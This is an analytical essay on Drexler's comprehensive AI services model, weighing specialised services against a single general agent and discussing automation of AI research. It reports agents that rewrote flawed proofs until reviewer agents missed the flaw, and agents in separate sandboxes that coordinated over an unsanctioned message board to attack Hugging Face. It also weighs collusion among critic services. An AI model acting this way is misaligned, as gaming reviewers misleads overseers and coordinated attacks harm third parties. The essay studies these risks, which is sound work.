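A collection with millions of services needs a way to find the right one for a task. Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service is a tile that covers some of them. Broad services are large tiles, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet. Development services can fill a gap by producing a new service, but this takes more time and resources than using an existing one.

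He also suggests how software might do the matching. Neural networks can represent a text, a picture or a product as a list of numbers, so they could represent tasks and services in the same way. A common measure of how close two lists are is their cosine similarity,

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

where q stands for the request and k for a service. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that there are only two numbers, one for how far a task involves images and one for how far it involves language. A request to read a handwritten prescription might be (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is 0.6 to a photograph classifier at (1, 0), 0.8 to a translator at (0, 1) and 0.96 to a handwriting reader at (0.8, 0.6), so the request goes to the handwriting reader.

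Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers and can be very fast. Drexler cites a method that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba used this method to recommend products.

But assigning work is harder than recommending products. A request like "Find out why our sales fell" does not match any one service. Something must first divide it into smaller questions, which requires an understanding of businesses and customers. Drexler's method could then find a service for each question. He thinks the picture of tiles would be useful even if another way of matching worked better.

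### Learning and competence

Drexler argues that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse the ability to learn with the ability to perform tasks. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve a difficult problem.

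AI developers routinely separate learning from use. A released model can stay fixed while it answers millions of questions, learning from none of them, as its developers train the next version elsewhere. That version can learn from what all the copies of the present one have done. If N machines do similar work and send back their records, developers can gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time it would take with one machine. A person who drives for an hour a day needs nearly three years to drive for 1,000 hours, but 1,000 cars can together do that much driving in an hour.

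The training cost per machine also falls to 1/N. If the developers promptly correct every new kind of error, each machine's chance of encountering a given error falls to about 1/N as well.

A new machine can acquire the resulting skill just by downloading a file, whereas every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning. Drexler estimates that teaching elementary mathematics takes millions of person-years every year. The table summarizes his wider comparison of evolved and engineered intelligence.

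| | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | a separate organism | a system of components |
| Source of new abilities | gradual evolution | research and development |
| Source of new individuals | birth and growth | downloaded files |
| Basis for learning | the individual's own experience | pooled training data |
| Spread of knowledge | teaching and imitation | copying a model |
| Skills required | general life skills | skill at a particular task |
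| Measure of success | reproduction | usefulness for a purpose |
| Changing itself, existing continuously and acting in the world | necessary | optional |

The row on skills is the most relevant to whether superhuman AI needs breadth. A squirrel that could only crack nuts would soon starve or be eaten, so evolution never produces one. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can stay in use for years, because people and other programs do everything else. Each human mind may therefore be broad because animals need breadth to survive, which is no reason to expect every part of a superhuman system to be broad.

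Separating learning from competence works less well when a job depends on recent events. An AI assistant on a six-month building project has to know what the architect decided last week and cannot wait for the next model release. It could keep notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rereading them can replace memory over weeks of work.

Drexler concedes that developing a general ability to learn may plausibly require human-like learning from human-like experience, since humans are the only known example of general intelligence. If so, developers might have to imitate part of how humans develop to build a good development service, even if the services it produced were nothing like people.

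### How research could speed itself up

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion to begin with a machine that could design better machines. Drexler thinks the same acceleration could come from ordinary research and development, in four steps.

1. Researchers identify the separate tasks in AI research, such as inventing training methods, searching for better network designs, writing tests and designing chips.
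2. They automate the tasks that existing AI can do. By 2017 they had programs that searched for better network designs, although people still had to define what the programs searched through.
3. They use the results to build better AI tools.
4. They use those tools to automate more of the tasks, and go back to step 3.

With each round, people have to contribute less effort for the same progress, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to this.

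The technology as a whole can improve without any program modifying itself. One program can help design a second, and the second can help design a third, while all three stay exactly as their developers released them. Technology already improves in much the same way when one laboratory uses another's discoveries.

Drexler argues that a self-improving agent would not be a shortcut to superhuman capability. The agent would still have to do all the research tasks, and its builders would also have to fit all those abilities into one system. It would also need to be good at AI research before it could make itself superhuman at everything else, so its developers would first have a powerful research tool that they could use to build whatever they liked.

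He puts the core of his case in three lines:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks.

The conclusion follows, but it does not specify what kind of AI will do the work. It would be true even if one human-like AGI took over every researcher's job. To show that no such system is necessary, Drexler also needs the premise that every research task can be automated separately. He supports this premise by observing that the tasks are only loosely connected and that none requires universal competence.

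That seems right for chip design, but less obviously right for deciding which of fifty ideas deserves a year of work, because a good answer might draw on almost everything a researcher knows. A single exception could make a great difference. Suppose a project has ten tasks that must be done in sequence, each task takes people ten days, and AI can do any automated task 100 times faster.

| Tasks automated | Length of project |
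|---|---|
| none | 100 days |
| eight | 20.8 days |
| nine | 10.9 days |
| all ten | 1 day |

If choosing the idea is the only task that still needs a person, research becomes about nine times faster but can't go beyond that, however much the other nine tools improve. Automating that last task would make research almost eleven times faster again. Drexler's premise therefore matters most for the final, explosive stage. The earlier stages require only that some tasks be separable, and a ninefold acceleration would already be enormous. He warned in 2019 that focusing only on full automation would distract people from the effects of partial automation, and laboratories have automated far more of their work since.

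### Designing a drug

Drexler uses biomedical research as an example of work that people often imagine assigning to one powerful agent but that specialised services could do. Developing even a single treatment requires competence in many distinct areas, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating the whole field as one task for one system to learn.

Imagine that a group of hospitals wants a drug to slow an inherited kidney disease. A collection of services might proceed like this:

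1. *Specification.* A conversational service asks the doctors what they need. They want a daily pill that is safe to take for decades.
2. *Literature search.* A second service reads the published research and finds evidence that an overactive protein causes the damage.
3. *Structure prediction.* A program like AlphaFold predicts the protein's shape.
4. *Design.* Another program proposes molecules that would fit into a pocket in the protein and block it.
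5. *Synthesis planning.* A chemistry service works out how to make each molecule.
6. *Testing.* Laboratory robots make the most promising ones and try them on cells. Trials in animals and people follow, under the human supervision that the law requires.
7. *Criticism.* A separate service looks for reasons why the drug might fail, such as a resemblance to a known poison.

The order need not be fixed. In the central stage of Drexler's outline of an automated design system, programs repeatedly propose, simulate and score designs, and save useful results in a library for later projects.

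Structure prediction and synthesis planning need very little knowledge outside their own fields. The conversational service and the literature search need a good command of language, which in today's systems usually comes from broad training. But whatever divides the task into steps and combines the results needs the most breadth.

The list is based on the assumption that the answer is a pill that blocks a protein, but it might have been a gene therapy, a change of diet or a better dialysis machine. Choosing among these treatments requires some knowledge of genetics, engineering, hospital budgets and how patients live, and none of the seven services needs to have all of it.

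Combining the results is just as demanding. Suppose that molecule A blocks the protein twice as well as molecule B, but takes 20 chemical steps to make instead of 6. If 80 per cent of the material survives each step, the chemists end up with about 1 per cent of it as A (0.8²⁰) or 26 per cent as B (0.8⁶). The critic also flags that A might damage the liver in one patient in a thousand. Every service has done its job, but which molecule is better still depends on how quickly the disease kills, how long patients would take the drug and what other treatments doctors could offer.

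A failure can also be hard to trace. If a molecule blocks the protein perfectly and the disease continues, the fault probably lies in the second step, in an old study whose researchers mistook a symptom for a cause. A coordinator has to connect the laboratory result with a weakness in the statistics of that study, done ten years earlier.

Drexler would answer that managing experts requires only some of their knowledge. The head of a chemical plant does not have to be its best chemist. Drexler also expects people to keep making the most important decisions, while AI systems set out the options and their costs, benefits and risks. A human director using superhuman AI services might well develop better drugs than any purely human team, and none of those services would need human-like general intelligence.

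The task still requires breadth, which the director supplies. If AI is to surpass people at the whole task without the director's help, that breadth has to come from a coordinating system or from several services that share the coordination. The AI would still need much less breadth than a human has, because designing a drug does not require following a film or comforting a friend. The example therefore suggests that a superhuman collection of services must be broad across its own field, but not across everything people do.

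CAIS would refute the single-system reading of the necessity claim only if its services could do the coordinating without a broad system among them. It could not refute the collection reading, because a comprehensive set of services is broad by definition.

### Collectives of minds and agents

Companies and universities already do things that no individual could, so Drexler says that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations. In 1998, Bostrom declined to count a company or the scientific community as a superintelligence. In his 2014 book, he allowed for a *collective* superintelligence, made up of many smaller intellects, if its overall performance across many very general fields was vastly better than that of anything that exists now, including today's organisations.

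Bostrom thought collectives do best on problems that divide easily into parts members can work on at once, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. Some problems might not divide this way, and a single better mind might solve them when no number of ordinary ones could. He added that a collective superintelligence could eventually build such a mind.

His definition leaves the members largely unspecified, so they could be people or a million copies of a human-like AGI. A collective of such AGIs would be superhuman, but human-like general intelligence would still have come first. A collective is an alternative route only if its members lack human-like general intelligence.

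In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that a group of AI agents may reach this level of ability before any single agent does. An agent here is an AI system that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program. They acknowledge Drexler's model as a precedent, but he mostly describes services that people develop on purpose, while they worry about a general intelligence that nobody planned.

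Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D runs programs to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary. In their view, the group can then do financial analysis although no single agent can.

That is true of the four agents as described. But they differ mainly in their tools, and one model with a search engine and the ability to run programs could do all four jobs. The example shows how agents can combine the tools and information they have access to. It is weaker evidence that they can combine separate kinds of intelligence, and agent A still needs knowledge of what belongs in a financial report.

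Their economic argument is better. A company that sorts a million invoices a day does not want to pay for the most capable model if a cheap specialist is good enough. Such demand could produce many different agents, and shared technical standards already help agents exchange requests and use the same tools. Software agents can also communicate faster than people, and one coordinator could deal directly with every member of a large group, which a human manager cannot do.

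General ability might then grow slowly as agents acquired more skills, or appear suddenly when somebody introduced a better "orchestrator", the program that divides up tasks and assigns them. Suppose the agents on a network can already do every part of running a small business, but existing orchestrators lose track after 20 assignments. A new orchestrator that can manage 2,000 might suddenly let the network run the whole business, although none of the agents has changed. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability might even emerge without a central orchestrator, if agents could find one another and buy the skills they lacked.

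Such a change would be easy to miss, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any one member's ability, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. The patchwork could also include people. If the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs, such as physical repairs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

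### A composed system in 2026

Google's AI co-mathematician comes close to these descriptions. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of agents that work on a problem together. A project coordinator agrees the goals with the user and gives each goal to another coordinator, which can call on agents that search the literature, write programs or look for proofs. Reviewer agents check the results. An agent cannot declare a program finished until it passes its tests and a reviewer accepts it. A report is complete only when every reviewer approves it.

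In May 2026 this system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model on which Google based it, had scored 19 per cent. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers could not see them. The system solved three problems that no previously tested AI had solved, and failed on two that at least one other system had solved.

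The comparison was not entirely equal, because Epoch AI normally limits how much text a model can generate during the test, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and up to 48 hours for each problem. Extra attempts alone can raise a score considerably. If a model had a 19 per cent chance on each attempt at every problem, and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer, three independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.81³ = 47 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, and real checkers make mistakes. Even so, extra attempts could account for some of the gain, so the higher score alone does not establish the value of dividing the work among specialised agents.

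On another set of research problems, Zheng and colleagues found that the system had turned a question about geometric tilings into a long list of true-or-false conditions and given the list to a standard program for solving them. Gemini on its own attempted a theoretical solution, which was far harder. The solving program, which is as narrow as a chess engine, did the part of the work that would have overwhelmed a person. The language model supplied the much wider mathematical knowledge needed to recognise that a question about tilings could take this form.

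Criticism by other agents also has limits. Zheng and colleagues report that when an agent could not repair a flawed argument, it sometimes rewrote the argument until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw, although this was relatively rare. Drexler expects independent critics to make a collection of services more reliable, but reviewers that run on the same model as the agent they are reviewing may well share its blind spots.

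People sometimes supplied what the agents lacked. The mathematician Marc Lackenby asked the system about an open problem on finite groups, and a reviewer agent rejected the proof it produced. Lackenby read the rejected proof, liked its strategy and saw how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote a complete proof. Because he chose the problem and found the missing step, the system was an excellent tool used by an expert in this case, not a patchwork AGI even in the weaker sense.

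Google built the system from standard language models with no special training, so its higher score came from the surrounding software and the extra computing power. This supports part of Drexler's case, because it shows that engineers can sometimes get much better results without first building a more capable model.

Google built the co-mathematician around broad models, so it does not show that narrow parts are enough. Unlike Stockfish, most of its agents are not specialists. Many run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can also write a poem or plan a holiday, but have different instructions and tools. Tomašev and colleagues allow for a patchwork whose agents are all copies of one model, but the patchwork's breadth would then come largely from that model.

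A stricter test would replace the general model with separate programs for reading papers, choosing a strategy, writing code and checking proofs, each trained only for its own job. If they solved as many problems as the general model, that would be strong evidence against the single-system reading. The programs for reading papers and choosing a strategy would probably be the hardest to keep narrow.

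## Would one general agent outperform a collection of specialised services?

Even if engineers could build a superhuman collection of services entirely from narrow parts, a single broad system might do the same work better or more cheaply. Richard Ngo takes roughly this view in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything better than a human. For example, a program trained on court documents might imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. But he expects services to merge over time into something much like one agent with an open-ended goal, and he thinks unified agents, once they exist, will eventually overtake collections of services.

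One of Ngo's reasons is that humans are our only example of general intelligence, and humans are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. A single case is weak evidence about machines. The evidence is stronger if, as he suggests, AI progress is like evolution in relying less on deliberate design than on a semi-random search with a great deal of computing power. His other arguments are mostly about efficiency and do not depend on the human example.

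### The cost of dividing a task

Ngo argues that many complex tasks are hard to divide into parts, and gives writing his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and changed during the writing. He does not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

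Information also gets lost between services. Suppose a customer phones a company and says "Well, that's just wonderful" in a furious voice. One service transcribes the call, and a second, which receives only the words, classifies it as praise. A single network trained on the recordings could have used the tone. Engineers could add a label for tone to the transcript, but they would have to know in advance that tone matters, and do the same for pauses, background noise and anything else that might matter.

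The losses add up over a long project. If each handover preserves 95 per cent of the details that matter, only 36 per cent remain after 20 handovers (0.95²⁰). More services also mean many more possible connections. With n services there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten services have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. Sending everything through a coordinator reduces the connections to one per service, but the coordinator must then know what each service needs. Ngo thinks such an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from limited services too. If so, they disagree about how well that arrangement could compete.

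Drexler replies that separate components can be more reliable because developers can train each one in depth. A system that learns only from roads may rarely see a child chase a ball, but a component for predicting human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds, where it is common. He also asks what inputs, internal design and measure of success developers could use to train one system to converse, drive and do AI research, all efficiently and well.

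The playground example shows the value of wide experience more than of separation, because a single model trained on videos of both roads and playgrounds would have the same advantage. Drexler's question about training was a good one in 2019, when researchers struggled to transfer learning even between similar games. Part of the answer has since come from language models, which learn a great many skills from the single task of predicting text.

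Ngo accepts systems with separate parts but objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each part does and how the parts communicate. He expects systems that learn these things for themselves to do better. If we drop the requirement, he says, we could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and we could no longer infer anything about safety from the term.

How much is lost by dividing a task among services therefore depends on what information the services must share. A chess position fits on one line of text, so a chatbot loses nothing by sending it to a chess program. Understanding why an architect rejected three earlier designs may take months of shared work. Ngo's argument is convincing for tasks that require this kind of understanding. A service could read the project's complete record, but a service that could understand all of it would no longer be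 narrow.

### Tools and agents

Drexler expects people to keep directing AI services. This resembles an older proposal to build only "tool AI". A tool, such as a route planner, works out the best action and reports it to a person, whereas an agent, such as a self-driving car, carries the action out. The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people usually want results more than advice.

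People can also slow a system down. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each decision in high-frequency trading, improving the program can at most double the speed of each decision. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. Gwern reports that from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won.

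Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. People can guide and monitor the work without taking part in every step, and he says this need not slow it down. His argument is persuasive for slow decisions, since a day of human review adds only 1 per cent to a 100-day project, but not for a trade that takes a thousandth of a second.

Ngo raises a harder case, in which a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company would have no reason to keep the executive, and might give the AI an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. The history of advanced chess suggests that people could become unable to improve on an AI's decisions wherever the goal is fixed and easy to measure. But when a health service decides which treatments to fund, people also contribute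 by saying what they want, which remains necessary however skilful the program is.

Gwern's more ambitious claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent. For example, a potter might want to know, to the nearest degree, where in a 1,000-degree range a glaze starts to crack. Testing at random temperatures would take something like a thousand firings. Always testing the midpoint of the remaining range would take only ten, because each firing halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a theoretical result of this kind. On a simple problem, a learner that can choose its examples needs roughly log(1/ε) of them to reduce its error rate to ε, compared with roughly 1/ε for a learner that can't.

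A system might also choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to think, or how to design its successor. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always give an answer instead of acting. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build, sometimes need more data, and can take far more computing power to train.

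A collection of services could also finish in ten firings by making the same choices. One program could pick the next temperature, a second could run the kiln and a third could update the estimate. Fewer firings are needed because each result determines the next test, which does not require a single agent.

But the three programs together then behave much like an agent, since they choose actions to reach a goal. Drexler himself says there is no bright line between agents and other systems. Some differences remain. The programs stop when they have found the temperature, none of them plans beyond the next firing, and the potter can replace one without retraining the others. If somebody gave a similar collection a permanent memory, an unlimited goal and the power to commission new services, most of these differences would disappear, and we could infer little about the system's behaviour from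 the fact that people had built it as a collection.

Turning a tool into an agent may also be easy. Yudkowsky remarked in his debate with Ngo that an AI that only produces plans becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a motor. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan a tool can find may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because the AI is among the most useful resources its owner has. The owner could reject such a plan, but would often have good reason to accept it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

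Gwern is therefore probably right that systems that act will displace many that only advise. But an agent can be narrow. AlphaGo chose its own moves and learned from the consequences, but it could only play Go. Gwern's argument supports a collection of narrow agents as much as it supports one general agent.

### One training run, many uses

People use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. Ngo infers that if many services turn out to need similar faculties, combining them will be more efficient, especially if the combined system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Foundation models are the clearest example so far. A developer trains one large model on very broad data, then adapts it to many uses with little extra effort.

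Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, and it did not discuss this possibility. It gave many readers the impression that developers would train a model from scratch for each task, starting with whatever was cheapest to automate.

A simple calculation shows when sharing pays. Let F be the cost of the broad model, a the cost of adapting it to one task and s the cost of a separate model for one task. For n tasks, the broad model is cheaper if

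F + na < ns, or n > F / (s − a).

If the broad model costs £900 million, each adaptation £1 million and each separate model £10 million, adapting the broad model is cheaper once there are more than 100 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, it costs £1.9 billion instead of £10 billion. The broad model has to exist before anyone can adapt it, but hundreds of services may follow soon afterwards, whereas separate models would arrive one after another.

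Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, seems at first to give further support to general systems. He reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that built in facts about words and the human vocal tract. When a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov at chess, many researchers complained that people did not play that way. Sutton describes the losing approach as "human-centric".

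The lesson counts against some versions of CAIS. Engineers who divide medical research into a literature search, a design stage and a review are building in a human idea of how to divide the work, much as the losing entrants built in ideas about speech. A system that learned its own division might do better. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest specialists and, where necessary, combining them in systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". Sutton's examples give reason to doubt that engineered coordination will stay ahead of learned coordination as computing power grows.

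But Sutton is writing about general methods, and most of the winners he describes were specialised systems. The program that beat Kasparov and the speech recognisers could not do each other's tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they argue for concentrating on proteins. The bitter lesson favours neither one general system nor many specialists, as long as both learn by methods that can use more computing power.

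Drexler has since acknowledged that language models are far from anything he had anticipated. He accepts that they significantly weaken his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be too complicated, though he does not think they defeat it. He still believes his account of AI as specialised services describes the present well, because general ability makes specialisation easier. Developers use extra training or instructions to turn the same kind of language model into a translator, a programmer or a medical adviser.

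This is a good description of how companies use AI, but it changes what CAIS can show about the necessity claim. A service can be specialised because it has a narrow job or because it has narrow abilities. Drexler's example, a translation system, has a narrow job but could draw on very broad knowledge of the world. If every service is a broad model with a narrow job, the collection contains general systems from the start. Only services with narrow abilities would be evidence against the single-system reading.

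Developers still have reasons to build some specialised services, chiefly lower running costs. But a small, cheap model may be a reduced version of a broad one, in which case the broad model came first.

### Problems nobody has solved before

Broad ability might matter most for problems unlike anything in the training data. Yudkowsky thinks that strong results on such problems come from deep, general problem-solving ability, and that proposals for restricted systems usually overlook this. When someone suggests an AI with limits on what it may do or answer, he often replies that building it would take the same machinery as AGI. He doubts that answering any restricted set of questions could "save the world" without requiring a dangerously general mind.

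A rival view is that search is enough wherever a computer can check the answers. Goldfeder and colleagues say that systems with well-defined objectives can surpass people without imitating them, through self-play, evolutionary search or exploration in simulations. The checking program has to identify a good answer when given one, but it doesn't have to be able to find one.

When there are too many possibilities to check, a program must learn which ones are worth trying. A protein of 100 units, each of one of 20 kinds, could have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences. AlphaZero learned which chess moves were worth trying entirely from its own games. A narrow program looking for a new depression treatment would have little opportunity to learn what to try next, because each trial takes months and the crucial idea might come from research on sleep or the immune system.

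Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about how far simulations could replace such slow experience. Ngo expects rich enough artificial environments to be hard to create. Yudkowsky does not expect this to delay progress much, because setting a hard problem takes less effort than solving it. If he is right, specialised systems could practise in those environments too, which would weaken the case that a general one is needed.

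Long problems have a further difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues cite a formula of LeCun's for the chance that a language model gets through n steps without a mistake, if it has a probability e of going wrong at each one:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a system has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 500 steps correctly is 0.7 per cent. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this compounding of errors as a weakness of language models. But if the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the chance of success rises to 61 per cent. Carl Shulman, commenting on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, argued that making fewer errors per step could bring disproportionate gains in fields such as programming and engineering.

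The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Suppose a perfect checker examines every step and the system gets one independent second attempt at each step it fails. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so an error rate of 1 per cent becomes 0.01 per cent, and the chance of completing all 500 steps is 95 per cent. Good checking can therefore make up for limited ability. Where no reliable check exists, the system must get more steps right the first time, and Yudkowsky's view is much more plausible.

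### Could the services collude?

A collection of specialised services might perform well and still be a poor choice if the services colluded against their users. Drexler claims that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems "can readily be avoided" because it is fragile. He would give the systems different knowledge, abilities and roles. Some would compete to propose solutions and others to find faults. The critics would keep no memory of earlier dealings, so they could not learn to return favours.

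The benefit of using several critics depends on how different they are. If each has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and the chances are independent, three critics will all miss it in one case in a thousand, compared with one in ten for three copies with the same blind spot. Companies that adapt one foundation model for every role save money, but they may lose most of this protection.

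Keeping services apart can also be difficult. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board and 700 joined the attack.

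Those agents were helping one another to cheat, whereas the critics in Drexler's design would compete to expose cheating. The incident doesn't refute his design, but it does make "readily" look too optimistic. Developers would have to avoid giving services a channel and also prevent them from creating one. A single agent has no such barriers between its parts, so a collection can still be safer if its developers enforce them.

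Barriers to collusion between services also hinder useful communication. Ngo argues that CAIS faces a dilemma, because more powerful services are harder to make individually safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine in a way that can compete with a unified agent.

### Which design suits which work?

Goldfeder and colleagues point out that planning can require an impractical amount of computation if a system must be ready for any environment and any goal. A specialist avoids the worst cases by limiting both. This helps only when the job stays within those limits. The table lists some job features that would favour each design.

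| Feature of the work | Favours narrow services | Favours one broad system |
|---|---|---|
| Information passed between steps | short and exact | a long shared history |
| Checking of results | fast and automatic | slow, or a matter of judgement |
| Knowledge behind the tasks | little in common | much in common |
| Demand | a few tasks, repeated millions of times | many different tasks, each of them rare |
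| Human oversight | people must approve separate stages | people need to judge only the result |

Many large jobs, such as designing a drug, have features from both columns, so the obvious compromise is a broad model that calls narrow programs.

On the single-system reading, superhuman AI must first be one broadly competent system. Integration and shared training often make a broad system cheaper or better, but this doesn't rule out other approaches. The reading is probably false for large fields made up of separable tasks with quick, reliable checks. It remains unproven for open-ended research, because nobody has yet assembled a collection of specialised services that surpasses people there without including a broad system.

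The single-system view looks much stronger as a forecast, because broad language models already exist and most new services will probably depend on them. Ngo suggests that researchers will be biased against an equally good alternative to a single goal-directed agent, because people think in terms of individuals with goals. If so, a general agent could arrive first partly because its designers found it easier to imagine, and not only for efficiency.

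## Is AI research being automated before any system has human-like general intelligence?

AI companies use their own systems to develop the next ones and publish figures on how much of the work those systems do. This makes AI research the most direct test of Drexler's account, in which people automate the field one task at a time and each advance helps with the next.

### Two forecasts

If Drexler is right, machines should gradually take over more of the tasks in AI research. Epoch AI's list of these tasks could help to show whether this is happening. It covers more than sixty tasks in six categories, and Epoch AI rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. On Drexler's view, the ratings should keep rising until no low ones are left.

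On the rival view, well-defined tasks would get high ratings, while other tasks would stay low until some system acquired a general ability that they all require. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes a sequence of this kind, in which a laboratory first creates an AI as good as its top researchers, then runs millions of copies and uses their discoveries to train a smarter generation. The powerful feedback begins only after the general researcher exists.

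Both views predict that AI will take over some tasks early, so a rise in automation does not favour either. They differ about the last tasks to be automated. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see the growing role of AI in company research as evidence that full automation is on its way. That inference is sound only if the remaining tasks are like the ones AI has already learned to do.

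### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose an engineer spends eight hours writing a change to a program and two hours reviewing it. If AI can write the change 100 times faster, the job takes 2.08 hours instead of 10, which makes it 4.8 times faster. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over and s is how many times faster it does that part.

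| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

In the engineer's case, reviewing now takes 96 per cent of the time. If AI wrote the code 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the overall speed-up would rise only from 4.8 to just under 5. Halving the review time instead would raise it to 9.3.

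The formula assumes that the human part of the work stays the same, but often it doesn't. If the engineer needs four hours to review code that nobody on the team wrote, the speed-up falls to 2.5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. AI can help with reviewing too. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai, leaving the rest for people to find.

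People also use AI for work they would otherwise never have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes did not save four years of research.

Judgement can matter less when researchers can run more experiments. A researcher with ten ideas may simply try them all instead of choosing carefully which one to test. The choice then no longer delays the work, even though nobody has automated it. This only works with enough computing power for all ten experiments and a clear way to tell which idea succeeded.

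### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is a share of lines of code, so it doesn't show how difficult the code was to write. It also differs from p in the formula. If engineers used to spend 40 per cent of their time writing code, and Claude took over 80 per cent of that at 100 times the speed, p would be 32 per cent and the engineers would work only about 1.5 times as fast as before.

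Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September 2026. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything from finding a problem to putting the solution into use. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

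In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated or led in over 90 per cent of the work, but operated fully autonomously in none of it. Anthropic based the figures on internal records, such as messages between staff, and said its own models made the ratings. The steep rise may partly reflect where the threshold for counting work as led by Claude was set. If many tasks were just below it, a small improvement in Claude's performance could have moved them all above it within a few months.

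OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set its research priorities.

None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate this for their own work. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research as a whole significantly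 faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

The two estimates are compatible, because research needs more than labour. The forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* points out that making a company's researchers five times faster would not necessarily make its research five times faster, because they would still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If 1% more labour accordingly produces about a third of a percent more research, four times as much labour produces only 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as much research.

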